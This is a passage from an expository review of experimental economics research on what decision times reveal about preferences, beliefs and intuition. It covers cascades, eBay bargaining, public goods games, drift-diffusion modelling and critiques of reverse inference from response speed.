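Eighty-four students played 50 rounds with the same partner, and 76 of them used a threshold in the last 25 rounds. For each of these 76, Schotter and Trevino took the signal she had spent longest deciding on in the first 25 rounds and subtracted the threshold she used in the last 25. The median difference was 3.5 points, or −4.3 when they used the signal with the second-longest decision time, and neither difference was significantly different from zero. The equilibrium threshold of 35.3 was too high by a median of 13.9 points. Schotter and Trevino conclude that decision times predict thresholds better than equilibrium theory does.

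This is true of the median but probably not of individual players. The differences had a standard deviation of 47 points for the longest time and 20 for the equilibrium threshold. If we treat the medians as averages, the typical error is about 48 points using the longest time and 25 points using the equilibrium, which predicts the same threshold for everyone. The longest time contains some information, since a signal from a randomly picked round would be too high by nearly 30 points at the median. But a student's own choices in the first half predicted the threshold far better, with a median difference of 0.06 points and a standard deviation of 20.

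Schotter and Trevino also report a "best predicting" time, which reduces the standard deviation to 27. For each student, they took the two signals with the longest decision times and kept whichever was closer to her eventual threshold. Nobody could make a forecast this way, because it requires knowing the threshold in advance.

A long pause in this game may also have a different cause. Before their long pause, about half of the students had responded quickly to a signal closer to their eventual threshold. Schotter and Trevino think these students were still learning where their threshold should be. If so, they paused partly to work out a rule, which can take time even when one action is clearly better.

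The students had no reason to disguise how long they took to decide, because their partners did not find out. After each round, they learned the state, the payoffs and how many in the pair had taken the risk.

### Hesitation that other players can see

In *Using Response Times to Infer Others' Private Information*, Frydman and Krajbich (2022) tested whether players can learn from each other's hesitation. They used an information cascade, in which people act in turn and end up copying earlier choices instead of using their own information. Seventy-two students, in groups of eight, guessed whether the true state was A or B, which were equally likely. Each student received a private signal that was right two-thirds of the time, and saw the earlier guesses but not the earlier signals. A correct guess earned $1.

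Suppose the first two students guess A. A third student whose signal favors B can infer that two signals have favored A and one has favored B, which makes A 67% likely. She should guess A, and so should everyone after her, whatever their signals. If the first two signals were both wrong, which happens one time in nine, the whole group can guess wrong.

When a student follows the majority, her guess hides her own signal, but her decision time partly reveals it. Students who guessed with the majority took 1.9 seconds on average when their own signal agreed with it and 3.9 seconds when it did not.

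In half of the rounds, the screen also showed how long each earlier student had taken, with no advice on what the times meant. Frydman and Krajbich looked at students in the fourth position or later whose signal conflicted with the previous guess. These students followed their own signal 66% of the time if the previous guess had been slow and 33% if it had been fast. When times were hidden, the figures were 43% and 38%, not a significant difference.

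Seeing times led students to break wrong cascades more often. When the first two signals had been wrong, students in this position guessed correctly 30% of the time if they could see times and 11% if they could not. But over all rounds, their average earnings rose only from $0.56 to $0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wrong cascades are rare, and doubting a slow predecessor is a mistake when the cascade is right. In a simulation by Frydman and Krajbich, average earnings rose only from $0.64 to $0.68 even when times revealed every signal perfectly.

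Students could have disguised their timing, but they had nothing to gain by doing so, since their pay did not depend on anyone else's guess. The distribution of times was about the same whether or not others could see them. The experiment therefore shows that people can interpret honest hesitation, but it did not test whether students would still hesitate honestly if they could gain by disguising their timing.

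### Disguise in bargaining

Hesitation can cost a bargainer money. A seller who takes a long time to reject an offer of $70 for an item listed at $100 may reveal that she would accept $75. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich, 2025) studies about a million exchanges on eBay, where buyers can offer less than the list price and sellers have 48 hours to respond.

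Sellers accepted higher offers faster and rejected them more slowly. As offers rose from 20% to 100% of the list price, the median time to accept fell from 2 hours to 0.8 hours. As offers rose from nothing to 70%, the median time to reject rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours. Sellers who had taken longer to reject a first offer were more likely to accept the buyer's second offer, even after allowing for its size, so the delay was informative about what the seller would accept.

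Sellers who attract high offers may differ from other sellers, so Cotet and colleagues also made 3,586 offers of their own, at varying prices, mostly on cheap trading cards. The effect of the offer price on the time to accept was nearly identical to that in the eBay data. The estimated effect on the time to reject was also similar, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero unless they counted expired offers as very slow responses.

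Sellers can't have spent most of these hours deliberating, because they also sleep, work and notice offers late. To fit a drift-diffusion model, Cotet and colleagues let non-decision time depend on the time of day. In one version, they also let it depend on the quality of the offer, because sellers may be interrupted more when a decision is hard. Some of the link between offers and times may therefore come from sellers putting a difficult decision aside. A buyer could still learn from the delay, but it wouldn't measure how long the seller had spent accumulating evidence.

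Waiting for better offers does not explain the pattern well. A seller who waits and gets no other offers should become more willing to accept, yet for offers between 60% and 90% of the list price, slower responses were less likely to be acceptances. Sellers who rejected very high offers also tended to do so quickly, so a fast rejection does not always mean the offer was bad.

Sellers on eBay can easily hide their deliberation by setting thresholds at which the site accepts or rejects offers automatically, and about 38% used at least one. The others could also have hidden it by answering every offer after the same delay. Their response times varied with the offers, so they evidently did not do this consistently, though the data cannot show how many tried.

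Buyers did not seem to use the information. They were less likely to make a second offer after a slow rejection, even though the slowness should have encouraged them. Cotet and colleagues considered several explanations, including impatience and fading interest in impulse purchases, and found little support for any of them.

*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) gives more direct evidence on disguise from a laboratory experiment. A seller named a price for a voucher whose value only the buyer knew. If the buyer rejected that price, the seller named a second one, but any gains from trade were then 20% smaller. In some rounds, the seller saw a message as soon as the buyer had decided, while in others the seller saw nothing until 11 seconds had passed.

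Buyers took longer to reject a price when they were giving up a larger profit. In the first half of the experiment, neither side seemed to notice that timing mattered. In the second half, sellers who could see how long buyers took asked for more after a slow rejection, and buyers whose timing was visible decided faster than buyers whose timing was hidden. But the visible times still varied with the profit at stake, so these buyers only partly hid it. In a separate experiment, subjects were given the times in writing, and 57 of 66 tended to ask for more after slower rejections.

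A buyer who wants to seem uninterested has to reject quickly, which is much harder than slowing down. She needs time to work out whether rejecting is worthwhile, and deciding on less evidence leads to more mistakes, whereas a player who has already decided can simply wait. A buyer could also have hidden her interest by always clicking at, say, the eighth second. This would have had almost no downside, because the round lasted 11 seconds anyway. It is a little surprising that buyers did not do this, and more experienced ones might.

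### Preferences without a sampling model

Most of these inferences do not depend on drifts or boundaries. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) study what follows from assuming only that stronger preferences lead to faster choices. In their framework, the gap in value between options x and y varies randomly around its true level from one choice to the next. The person picks whichever option the gap favors, and she chooses faster when the gap is larger. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster, or how the random variation is distributed.

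Option x is then revealed preferred to y if, at every time t, she is at least as likely to have chosen x by t as to have chosen y by t. Gonçalves uses the same kind of cumulative probability curve to define a faster action. The condition holds in the following example, which counts 100 choices by one person.

| Time | Chose x so far | Chose y so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 | 5 |
| 4 seconds | 55 | 12 |
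| 6 seconds | 65 | 20 |
| No limit | 70 | 30 |

This is enough because the choices made within 2 seconds are those in which the gap exceeded some size. We do not know that size, but gaps that large favored x 30 times and y 5 times. They also favored x more often than y at every other cutoff, so the gap must favor x on average.

In the next example, the person again chooses x more often, but the condition fails at 2 and 4 seconds.

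| Time | Chose x so far | Chose y so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5 | 30 |
| 4 seconds | 25 | 38 |
| 6 seconds | 50 | 39 |
| No limit | 60 | 40 |

Here she chooses x 60% of the time, but slowly, and y 40% of the time, but quickly. Suppose each choice of x reflects a gap of 1 and each choice of y a gap of 3. The average gap is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so y is better for her. If each choice of y instead reflects a gap of only 1.2, the average is +0.12 and x is better. The data are consistent with both cases, so we cannot tell from them which option she prefers.

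Most standard models assume that the randomness is symmetric. Under that assumption, choosing x more than half the time is enough to show that x is preferred, without data on decision times. With those data, an analyst can drop the assumption, at least when the condition holds.

The condition is also weaker than what the drift-diffusion model requires. With symmetric boundaries, that model requires x to be the more common choice at every decision time. In the first example, y is more common among the choices that took over 6 seconds (10 against 5), so the data don't fit that model, but x is still revealed preferred. Adding the same non-decision time to every choice doesn't change whether the condition holds. If people take longer to click one option than the other, the condition could fail, or could hold when it should not.

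### Tastes and beliefs in the same gap

In a game, the gap in value between two actions depends on both the player's tastes and her beliefs about others. Suppose a player loses 1 point by cooperating but gets satisfaction worth g points if the other player cooperates too. If she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q, the gap in favor of cooperating is gq − 1. A player with g = 2 and q = 0.9 has a gap of 0.8, and so does a player with g = 3 and q = 0.6. They should cooperate equally fast and equally often, although the second cares more about mutual cooperation and trusts the other player less. Observing more of their choices in the same game would not help to tell them apart.

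The interactive experiments avoid this problem to different degrees. In the cascade, every student earned $1 for a correct guess, so the gap depended almost entirely on beliefs. In the laboratory bargaining, the computer assigned the buyer's value, but rejecting a price was worthwhile only if the buyer expected a lower one to follow. In the global game, a student may have a low threshold because she trusts her partner to take the risk or because she doesn't mind risk herself. Her longest decision time may help to locate the threshold, but it can't show which of these reasons explains it.

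An experimenter can separate the effects of beliefs and tastes by fixing beliefs. If a player faces a computer that cooperates with a known probability, differences in decision time should mostly reflect tastes, although she may not care about a computer as she would about a person. The experimenter can also ask players for their beliefs. Gonçalves found that slower students stated beliefs slightly closer to the indifference point, but stated beliefs are noisy, and asking for them can change how people play.

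### Adding times to choices

An analyst who uses a sampling model can do more with decision times than rank preferences. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, propose a method based on the ratio of the average choice to the average time, where each choice is coded as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. In the drift-diffusion model with a constant boundary, this ratio equals the drift divided by the boundary.

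For the player with drift, noise and boundary all equal to 1, the average choice (0.88 − 0.12) and the mean time are both 0.76, so their ratio is 1.

When a person faces many problems, the analyst needs a formula that predicts the ratio for each one from the person's preferences, such as her impatience. If g is the predicted ratio, z the coded choice and t the time, the analyst chooses the preferences that minimize the average of tg²/2 − zg. For a single problem, the minimizing g is exactly the average choice divided by the average time. The method does not require the full distribution of times, and it still works if the starting point varies randomly around zero, which makes standard maximum likelihood estimation intractable.

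Choices alone identify only the product of drift and boundary. A person with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1.5 picks the better option 95% of the time, as does a person with a drift of 1.5 and a boundary of 1. Their mean decision times are 1.36 and 0.60. Echenique and colleagues can use choices to find the product and times to find the ratio of drift to boundary. They can then recover both numbers and separate a strong preference from a cautious stopping rule. However, their basic model omits non-decision time, so time spent reading would make the estimated ratio too small.

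Echenique and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Amasino and others on choices between earlier and later rewards. They fitted the model to 100 of each person's choices and used it to predict another 40. The predictions were wrong 6% of the time on average. Adding decision times made the model more accurate than fitting it to choices alone. It also produced larger discount factors, which usually means people give the future more weight. Echenique's team considers these estimates more credible because the model predicts better. That is reasonable, though a model can predict better without having the right parameters.

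The predictions of decision times are harder to judge. Echenique and colleagues report that 95% of observed times were within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. Under a drift-diffusion model with no drift, only about 83% of times would fall in that range, so the predicted spread may well have been too wide.

### Slow people and slow choices

Even if a person's slower choices reflect weaker preferences, the same may not be true when comparing different people. Someone with a drift of 1 and a boundary of 1.5 is slower on average than someone with a drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 1, so ranking them by time would suggest that the second person has the stronger preference, when hers is only a quarter as strong. A slow reader creates the same problem, because her extra reading time could be mistaken for indifference.

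Konovalov and Krajbich used decision times to rank people by loss aversion and impatience. The times would not have predicted these traits if they had mainly reflected differences in caution and reading speed. This is good evidence, but their subjects were mostly making simple choices that took 1 to 3 seconds, with little to read. Differences in reading speed probably matter more when people face a payoff table and a page of rules.

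Another reply is to estimate each person's caution and non-decision time separately. When Konovalov and Krajbich did this using decision times alone, the correlations between time-based and choice-based estimates rose for three of the four preferences, for instance from 0.36 to 0.53 for loss aversion. For dislike of having less than the other person, the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.09. They also had to drop people whose estimates hit the limits of the allowed range, including 16 of 39 in the experiment on delayed rewards. Separate estimates need many choices per person, but a one-shot game provides only one.

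A simpler remedy is to compare each decision time with the same person's usual speed. Two or three unrelated practice choices might be enough to estimate that speed roughly, although someone who reads slowly may not be equally slow at predicting an opponent.

A player who wants to read an opponent's hesitation can rarely use these remedies. An eBay buyer usually sees one response from a stranger, and sellers differ in caution. In the model of Cotet and colleagues, more experienced sellers had lower boundaries and leaned more towards accepting. Among 1,127 sellers with at least 50 acceptances or rejections, 69% were faster to accept better offers, but only 53% were slower to reject them. Noise in the individual estimates pulls both figures towards 50%, so the true shares may be higher. Even so, a buyer who receives a slow rejection has little basis for judging whether the offer tempted the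 seller or the seller is slow in general.

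## When one option is chosen faster than another

Many experimenters compare decision times between options rather than between people. They average the times of those who gave money away and those who kept it, and conclude that the option with the shorter average is the intuitive one. Researchers have used this argument to decide whether people are intuitively generous or selfish, but their experiments have produced opposite answers.

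### From fast to intuitive

The argument starts from dual-process theories, another name for dual-system accounts. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intuitive choices take less time than deliberate ones.
2. People choose X faster than they choose Y.
3. So X is the intuitive option.

The first premise is a forward inference, from a mental process to the behavior it should produce, but the conclusion is a reverse inference, from the behavior back to the process. Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because something other than intuition may have made X fast. *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* raises a similar problem for studies that relate brain activity to performance.

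A reverse inference can still provide some evidence. Suppose X would be the faster option 90% of the time if it were intuitive and 50% of the time if it were not. A researcher who starts with even odds and finds that X is faster should then be 64% confident that X is intuitive. But if most people strongly prefer X, it might be faster 80% of the time even if it is not intuitive. The same finding should then raise her confidence to only 53%.

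### Instinctive and contemplative actions

Some of the best evidence for reading decision times this way comes from very large samples. In *Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning*, Rubinstein collected several thousand answers from students and lecture audiences, who played hypothetical games on a website that timed them without their knowledge. He classifies actions as instinctive, cognitive (involving reasoning), or "reasonless" (picked more or less at random).

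In one game, the player wins 2 points if both players pick their first action and 1 point if both pick their second, and the opponent loses the same amount. Of 2,029 students, 63% chose the first action, in a median of 37 seconds. The rest took a median of 50 seconds. Rubinstein thinks the larger payoff attracts players instinctively, while seeing that the opponent will try to avoid the larger loss takes some reasoning. That may be right, but 37 seconds is a long time for an instinctive choice, even allowing for reading. As Myrseth and Wollbrant argue in a commentary cited by Spiliopoulos and Ortmann, the faster of two choices may still be slow enough to be deliberate.

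A second game, played by 2,543 students, gives stronger evidence. Each player had four actions. Three of them each received between 31% and 33% of choices, but their median times were 76, 83 and 161 seconds. The slowest is the action that remains after a player repeatedly eliminates any action that is worse than another whatever the other player does. Unpopularity can't explain its longer time, since the three actions were chosen about equally often. Many of the people who chose it probably worked through the elimination.

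The times show that people used procedures of different lengths. A short procedure can still be a calculation, so those who chose faster did not necessarily act on instinct. Rubinstein, for example, classifies one of the faster actions as instinctive because its row has the highest average payoff, but finding that row takes some arithmetic.

His most striking result doesn't depend on the word "instinctive". Students had to guess two-thirds of the average of everyone's guesses between 0 and 100. The guess of 22, roughly two-thirds of two-thirds of 50, took a median of 157 seconds, compared with only 80 seconds for the neighboring guesses of 20, 21, 23, 24 and 25. Researchers had usually attributed all of these guesses to people who reason two steps ahead, but the difference in times suggests that most students who chose the neighboring numbers reached them some other way.

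Rubinstein says that in six of his eight examples, he partly used the response times to decide which actions were instinctive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $100, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the proposal. The median response time was 43 seconds for proposers who offered an even split and 52 to 56 seconds for those who offered less. He takes this as support for the view that an even split is instinctive for many people. But if the times are used to decide which actions are instinctive, the same times can't also be evidence that instinctive actions are fast.

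A short decision time also doesn't show whether an action was instinctive or reasonless. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to stop, and their joint earnings grow as the game continues. Rubinstein regards never stopping as the instinctive answer, but it took a median of 123 seconds. The fastest answers, at 80 seconds, were scattered stopping points between turns 2 and 97, and he considers those answers reasonless.

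Rubinstein later extended the idea from actions to players. He split the actions in ten games into a fast group and a slow group, which he called contemplative, and scored each player by how often she chose slow actions. A player's score in the other games only weakly predicted her choice in a given game, with rank correlations between about 0.05 and 0.15 in eight games and close to zero in two. The score depends on her choices and not on her own speed, so a player who decides quickly but favors slow actions counts as contemplative.

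He also asked 17 graduate students which group of actions in each game was more instinctive, without labeling the groups as fast or slow. Large majorities picked the fast group in seven games, and the students were about evenly split on the other three. This check is valuable because it does not use decision times, but economics students' judgments of what is intuitive only indirectly measure how other people decided.

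### Quick givers and slow givers

Rand, Greene and Nowak applied a similar argument to cooperation in a 2012 study. Groups of four played a public goods game in which each person had 40 units of money. The experimenters doubled every contribution and divided it equally among the group, so a person who contributed one unit got half a unit back. Medical Xpress (2012) reported that people who decided within 10 seconds contributed 67% of their money on average, while slower people contributed 53%.

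Rand and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness calculated. They also ran versions in which they made some people decide quickly and gave others more time and prompts to reflect. Imposing a time limit is a more direct test than a correlation, because players' preferences do not determine which group they are in. However, *Registered Replication Report* later found results consistent with no causal effect of time pressure.

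Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich (2014), in *Giving is a question of time*, found the opposite pattern in a much larger sample. They gave 3,483 German internet users two choices between cash and a guaranteed cut of one metric ton in carbon dioxide emissions. The cash was a random amount between 2 and 100 euros, drawn anew for each choice, and each person had a one-in-fifty chance of receiving what she chose. The experimenters randomized the order of the two buttons and set no default, so a difference in response effort cannot explain the results.

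The first time, 17% of people chose the emissions cut. They took about 40% longer than those who chose cash, or closer to 48% if we convert the regression coefficient exactly. Among the fastest tenth, who averaged 4 seconds, 9% chose the cut, compared with 35% among the slowest tenth, who averaged 70 seconds. The fastest people were evidently not clicking at random, since half of them would then have chosen the cut.

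The gap shrank to about 14% in the second choice. Lohse and colleagues also compared each person's two choices. People who switched from cash to contributing took 1.5 seconds longer the second time, while those who switched the other way were 4.2 seconds faster (p = 0.07 for the comparison). In a regression that accounts for the change in price, the same person took 8% longer to contribute than to take the cash. Much of the much larger gap between contributors and cash-takers therefore comes from differences between the people in the two groups.

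### A faster option without an intuitive pull

The standard drift-diffusion model can produce either result without assuming any role for intuition. Suppose half the players in a sharing game have a drift of 1 towards giving, and the other half have a drift of 0.25 towards keeping. All have boundaries at +1 (give) and −1 (keep), noise of 1 and no initial lean.

| Group | Give | Keep | Mean time for either choice |
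|---|---|---|---|
| Drift of 1 towards giving | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Drift of 0.25 towards keeping | 38% | 62% | 0.98 |

Giving and keeping take equally long within each group, but most givers come from the faster group and most keepers from the slower one. The average time for giving is therefore (0.88 × 0.76 + 0.38 × 0.98)/(0.88 + 0.38), or 0.83, and the average for keeping, calculated the same way, is 0.94. An analyst might conclude from this difference that generosity is intuitive, although no player is intuitively drawn to it.

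Suppose the experimenter makes giving more expensive, which shifts everyone's drift by 0.75 towards keeping. The first group then has a drift of 0.25 towards giving, and the second has a drift of 1 towards keeping. Keeping now takes 0.83 on average and giving takes 0.94, so the same analyst, studying the same people, would conclude that selfishness is intuitive.

This composition effect is modest compared with how much individual times vary in the model, so a study with one choice per person would need roughly 640 people to have an even chance of detecting it at the 5% level. A wider spread of drifts produces a larger effect. If 55% of people have a drift towards keeping of 3 and the other 45% have one of 0.25, 17% of people overall give, and giving takes 77% longer than keeping. That gap is larger than the one among the German internet users, who had the same share of givers.

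### Making the difference disappear and reverse

Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* that real decision times follow this pattern. They first analyzed a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to divide money with another. Twenty-five people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, a statistically significant difference that a researcher could easily read as evidence that selfishness is intuitive.

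But people had chosen the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the longer her generous choices took compared with her selfish ones (correlation 0.6). For people who chose each option about half the time, the difference in time was close to zero. Krajbich's team estimated how much each person valued the other person's money and used this to calculate the difference in value between the two options in each choice. When that difference was the same, selfish and generous choices took about equally long.

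They next showed that an analyst can create a difference in speed by selecting questions. In an existing experiment, 41 people had chosen between $25 now and a larger amount later. The designers had balanced the questions so well that people took the immediate money 53% of the time, and the two kinds of choice did not differ significantly in speed. Krajbich and colleagues then dropped the 76 questions in which waiting should have been attractive to a typical person. In the remaining 140 questions, people took the immediate money 68% of the time, and those choices were significantly faster than choices to wait (1.15 against 1.26 seconds).

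In their third experiment, they changed the payoffs of the public goods game that Rand, Greene and Nowak had used. Each of 175 people decided three times how much to contribute, with every unit contributed paying each group member 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units. Faster people should contribute more at all three returns if cooperation is intuitive, but only when the return is high if people simply choose the more attractive option faster. The table compares the average contributions of the faster and slower halves at each return. It also includes the other two studies, which divided people differently.

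| Experiment | Faster people | Slower people |
|---|---|---|
| Krajbich and colleagues, return of 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| Krajbich and colleagues, return of 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| Krajbich and colleagues, return of 0.9 | 70% | 58% |
| Rand, Greene and Nowak, return of 0.5 (within 10 seconds or longer) | 67% | 53% |
| Lohse and colleagues, first choice (fastest and slowest tenth) | 9% | 35% |

The order reversed between the lowest and highest return, as the preference account predicts. At 0.5, the return Rand, Greene and Nowak used, faster people contributed less, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In all five rows, slower people were closer to an even split, as we would expect if slow choices come disproportionately from people who are nearly indifferent.

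Confusion could produce part of the same pattern, since people who don't understand a public goods game may take a long time and then contribute half. Krajbich's team excluded the 29 people who failed comprehension questions. In another contribution game, which Rubinstein ran on his website, players who contributed exactly half were the fastest, so the middle option does not always attract slow players. Those who contributed everything were the slowest, at 130 seconds. Contributing nothing was the most popular choice and took 108 seconds.

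The more popular option is not always chosen faster, however. Rubinstein asked people to choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The first lottery received 62% of choices, but people who chose it took a median of 50 seconds, compared with 36 for the second. Multiplying each prize by its probability favors the first lottery, so some people may have chosen it after a calculation that the others skipped. Decision time depends on how a person reaches a preference as well as how strong it is.

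The dictator game results also do not rule out a small intuitive effect. Krajbich and colleagues found no significant difference among 25 people, which does not show that there is none. They also estimated each person's preferences from the same choices whose times they were trying to explain. They say their results are compatible with a general bias towards generosity. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that Merkel and Lohse also found no evidence that fairness is intuitive once they accounted for how difficult each person found the choice.

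### Does indifference explain the slow contributors?

Lohse and colleagues considered this explanation for their own data and rejected it. They reasoned that if near-indifference makes people slow, contributors should be faster than cash-takers when the cash is small, because contributing is then the easy choice. But contributors were slower in all five cash ranges. They took about 25% longer when the cash was 20 euros or less, and 42% to 51% longer in the higher ranges.

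This test is too demanding for a sample in which so few people contributed. Contributors should be faster only at prices where most people find contributing more attractive, and there may have been no such price. In the example with drifts of 3 and 0.25, everyone leans towards keeping, so the few who give are slow. The gap was smallest where the cash was smallest, as the indifference account predicts, but that could be chance, since a separate test for a trend across all prices was not significant (p = 0.67).

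The effect of price on decision times is harder to reconcile with that account. Most people took the cash, so a larger amount should have made that choice easier and therefore faster. But the price had no detectable effect on times in the first choice, and in the second, people were slightly slower when the cash was larger. Perhaps many of them had a fixed view about paying for emissions cuts and hardly considered the price, or perhaps larger sums made them more careful. A model with one drift that depends on the price and one constant boundary does not describe these times well.

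The study goes further than its data support when it concludes that contributing comes from deliberation. People who took longer may have been weighing the climate against the cash, as Lohse and colleagues suggest, or they may have felt pulled both ways for a minute without reasoning systematically.

### The dual-process reply

In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that an option shouldn't be called intuitive just because people choose it quickly. They call this mistake the labeling fallacy and point out that leading dual-process theorists had already rejected it. But they argue that the objection applies only to theories that attach such labels to responses. Other dual-process theories concern what triggers deliberation, and use decision times differently.

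Their main example is the base-rate problem. An experimenter tells people that a group consists of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and describes a randomly chosen member who sounds like an engineer. Given the numbers, the person is probably a lawyer, but most people follow the stereotype and answer "engineer". De Neys and Glumicic found that people took about 5 seconds longer to give the stereotypical answer when it conflicted with the numbers than when it agreed with them. So people who give the intuitive answer can still be slow, apparently because they notice the conflict.

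Pennycook and colleagues explain this with a model in three stages. The problem prompts one or more initial answers. If the person then detects that these conflict, she starts to deliberate. She may use the extra time to override the stereotype or to find reasons for keeping it, so a long decision time indicates that she deliberated but not what she concluded.

Conflict between options also slows people down in sampling models, as Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge, so they rely on a more specific result. When the group has 700 lawyers and 300 engineers, the conflict is milder than with 995 and 5, and people give stereotypical answers faster, but their times for answers that follow the numbers do not change. In the three-stage model, people who follow the numbers spend most of their time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions. People who follow the stereotype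 are faster when the conflict is milder because more of them never notice it.

A single drift-diffusion process with a constant boundary cannot produce this pattern in one person, because a change in that person's drift would affect the times of both answers equally. Pooling data from different people can produce it. Suppose 80% of people lean towards the stereotype, with a drift of 0.5 when the numbers are extreme and 1 when they are milder. The other 20% lean towards the numbers, with a drift of 1 when they are extreme and 0.5 when they are milder.

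| Answer | Mean time, extreme numbers | Mean time, milder numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the stereotype | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Follows the numbers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Milder numbers make the choice easier for the first group and harder for the second. Both groups give many of the answers that follow the numbers, so the two changes almost cancel out in the times for those answers. The example shows that we can't use the result to choose between the theories until someone examines individual people's times across many such problems. It doesn't show that the three-stage model is wrong, because we picked these drifts to produce the pattern.

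*Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, a 2015 paper Rand wrote with Evans and Dillon, also attributes slow choices in social dilemmas to conflict between the options. It reports that people decide faster when they give everything or nothing than when they give some amount in between. In Rubinstein's contribution game, however, the middle option was fast and full contributors were slow, so conflict is probably not the only thing that slows people down in these games.

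### Telling the causes apart

When one person facing one problem starts midway between constant boundaries, a drift toward one option does not by itself make her choose either option faster. If the boundaries move closer together over time, her choices of the option the drift favors are faster on average, because the other option makes up a larger share of her late choices than of her early ones.

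A starting-point bias comes closest to what researchers usually mean by an intuitive pull. Suppose a player has no drift but starts at +0.2 instead of zero, a little closer to giving. She gives 60% of the time. Her average time is 0.85 when she gives and 1.12 when she keeps. This difference is larger than the one in the example with two groups of players, and it has a different shape. The next table shows what share of the choices made at each moment are for giving.

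| Time of choice | One player with an initial lean of 0.2 | Two groups with different drifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 65% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |

The initial lean mostly affects the earliest choices, because noise soon outweighs it. In the pooled data, the share declines gradually as the players with strong preferences finish. An analyst with accurate times could therefore distinguish the two causes by looking at the fastest choices. But variation in reading time blurs these choices the most, and a difference of a few seconds could hide the early peak completely.

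The two causes also differ when the faster option is unpopular. Suppose the player still starts at +0.2 but has a drift of 1 towards keeping. She gives only 19% of the time, but takes 0.64 on average when she gives and 0.87 when she keeps. A quickly chosen option is therefore better evidence of an initial lean when people seldom choose it than when it is popular.

Unequal boundaries are psychologically different from an initial lean toward one option. A player might demand less evidence before giving than before keeping, perhaps because she would be more ashamed of a selfish mistake. But if she starts at zero with boundaries at +0.8 and −1.2, she is the same distance from each boundary as a player who starts at +0.2 with boundaries at +1 and −1, so their choices and decision times have the same distribution. Researchers can separate the two explanations only with further assumptions, such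 as that the difference between the boundaries changes during the decision, or that some manipulation affects caution but not the initial lean.

A mixture of two processes is the most literal version of dual-process theory. Alós-Ferrer has developed such a model, in which the automatic and deliberate processes are both diffusions and the automatic one is usually quicker. Suppose an automatic process with a drift of 3 towards giving determines a quarter of a player's choices, and a deliberate process with a drift of 0.5 towards keeping determines the rest. She gives in 45% of her choices, and giving takes 0.60 on average, while keeping takes 0.92.

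If the deliberate process also favored giving, with the same strength, giving would take 0.74 and keeping would still take 0.92. In this example, the option that deliberation opposes is faster when the two processes conflict and slower when they agree, as Alós-Ferrer's model predicts.

The pooled choices and times would be exactly the same if each person had only one process, with a quarter of the people always using the first drift and the rest always using the second. With one choice per person, as in the experiments on public goods, the composition effect therefore can't be distinguished from the dual-process model. Telling them apart requires many choices by the same person on the same problem. If her times form a fast cluster of mostly one choice and a slow cluster of mostly the other, differences between people can't be the reason, although her drift might still vary because of something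 other than two processes, such as attention.

Another way to check for a mixture is to use a manipulation, such as a distracting task, that changes only how often the automatic process takes over. Any decision time that is equally likely under both processes keeps the same overall frequency however often each process is used, so the distributions from all conditions must cross at that time. Changing a starting point or a boundary would not generally produce such a fixed crossing point. The test requires a lot of data, and it fails if the manipulation also changes how either process works.

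### Initial leans in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Repeated games provide more choices to analyze. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* estimates drifts, boundaries, starting points and non-decision times from two prisoner's dilemma experiments. In the first, 169 students in Madrid each played against eight neighbors at once on a virtual grid for 165 rounds. In the second, fixed pairs played for 100 rounds. Cooperation started at about 60% in both, then fell to about 20% on the grid and rose to almost 100% in the pairs.

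In the first round, the study estimates a drift of about zero and a starting point 55% to 60% of the way from defection to cooperation. With boundaries at +1 and −1, that is an initial lean of 0.1 to 0.2 towards cooperation. As the rounds went on, the drift moved towards defection on the grid and towards cooperation in the pairs, and it soon had more influence on choices than the initial lean. The study compares the two using a ratio that is 0 if the lean alone explains why cooperation differs from 50%, and 1 if the drift alone does. The ratio settled above 0.8 by round 20 on the grid and by round 50 in the pairs.

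The lean also changed to follow what other players were doing, so on the grid it moved towards defection. But the students paused after each of the first two phases of the experiment, and each time the lean returned to its original value. The researchers interpret this as a resilient intuition in favor of cooperation. It might instead reflect a reasonable hope that a new phase would go better, especially as the students' neighbors changed.

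The evidence for the initial lean is weaker than the evidence for the later drift. In the model, how often a player with no drift cooperates depends only on her starting point, so 60% cooperation fits a lean of 0.2. A drift of 0.2 with no lean also produces 60% cooperation, and only the distribution of decision times can distinguish the two. Each student made only one choice in the first round, so the analysis has to pool students whose drifts may have been very different. In the sharing example, the two groups together give 63% of the time, and giving is faster. Fitting one model to both groups as if they were a single player could wrongly attribute that pattern to a lean. The study's estimate of the ratio in the first round is about 0.5, but it is so uncertain that 0 is also possible.

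The study also treats the lean as intuition and the drift as rational deliberation, which is itself a reverse inference. A student who has defected for forty rounds may do so out of habit, and fitting the model to her quick, consistent choices would give a strong drift. Krajbich and colleagues note that intuitive processes should be insensitive to the details of a choice, which suggests a way to tell habit from deliberation. An experimenter could change the payoffs late in the game so that cooperating became the better action, and see whether the students with the strongest drift responded.

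## Fast mistakes and imposed time limits

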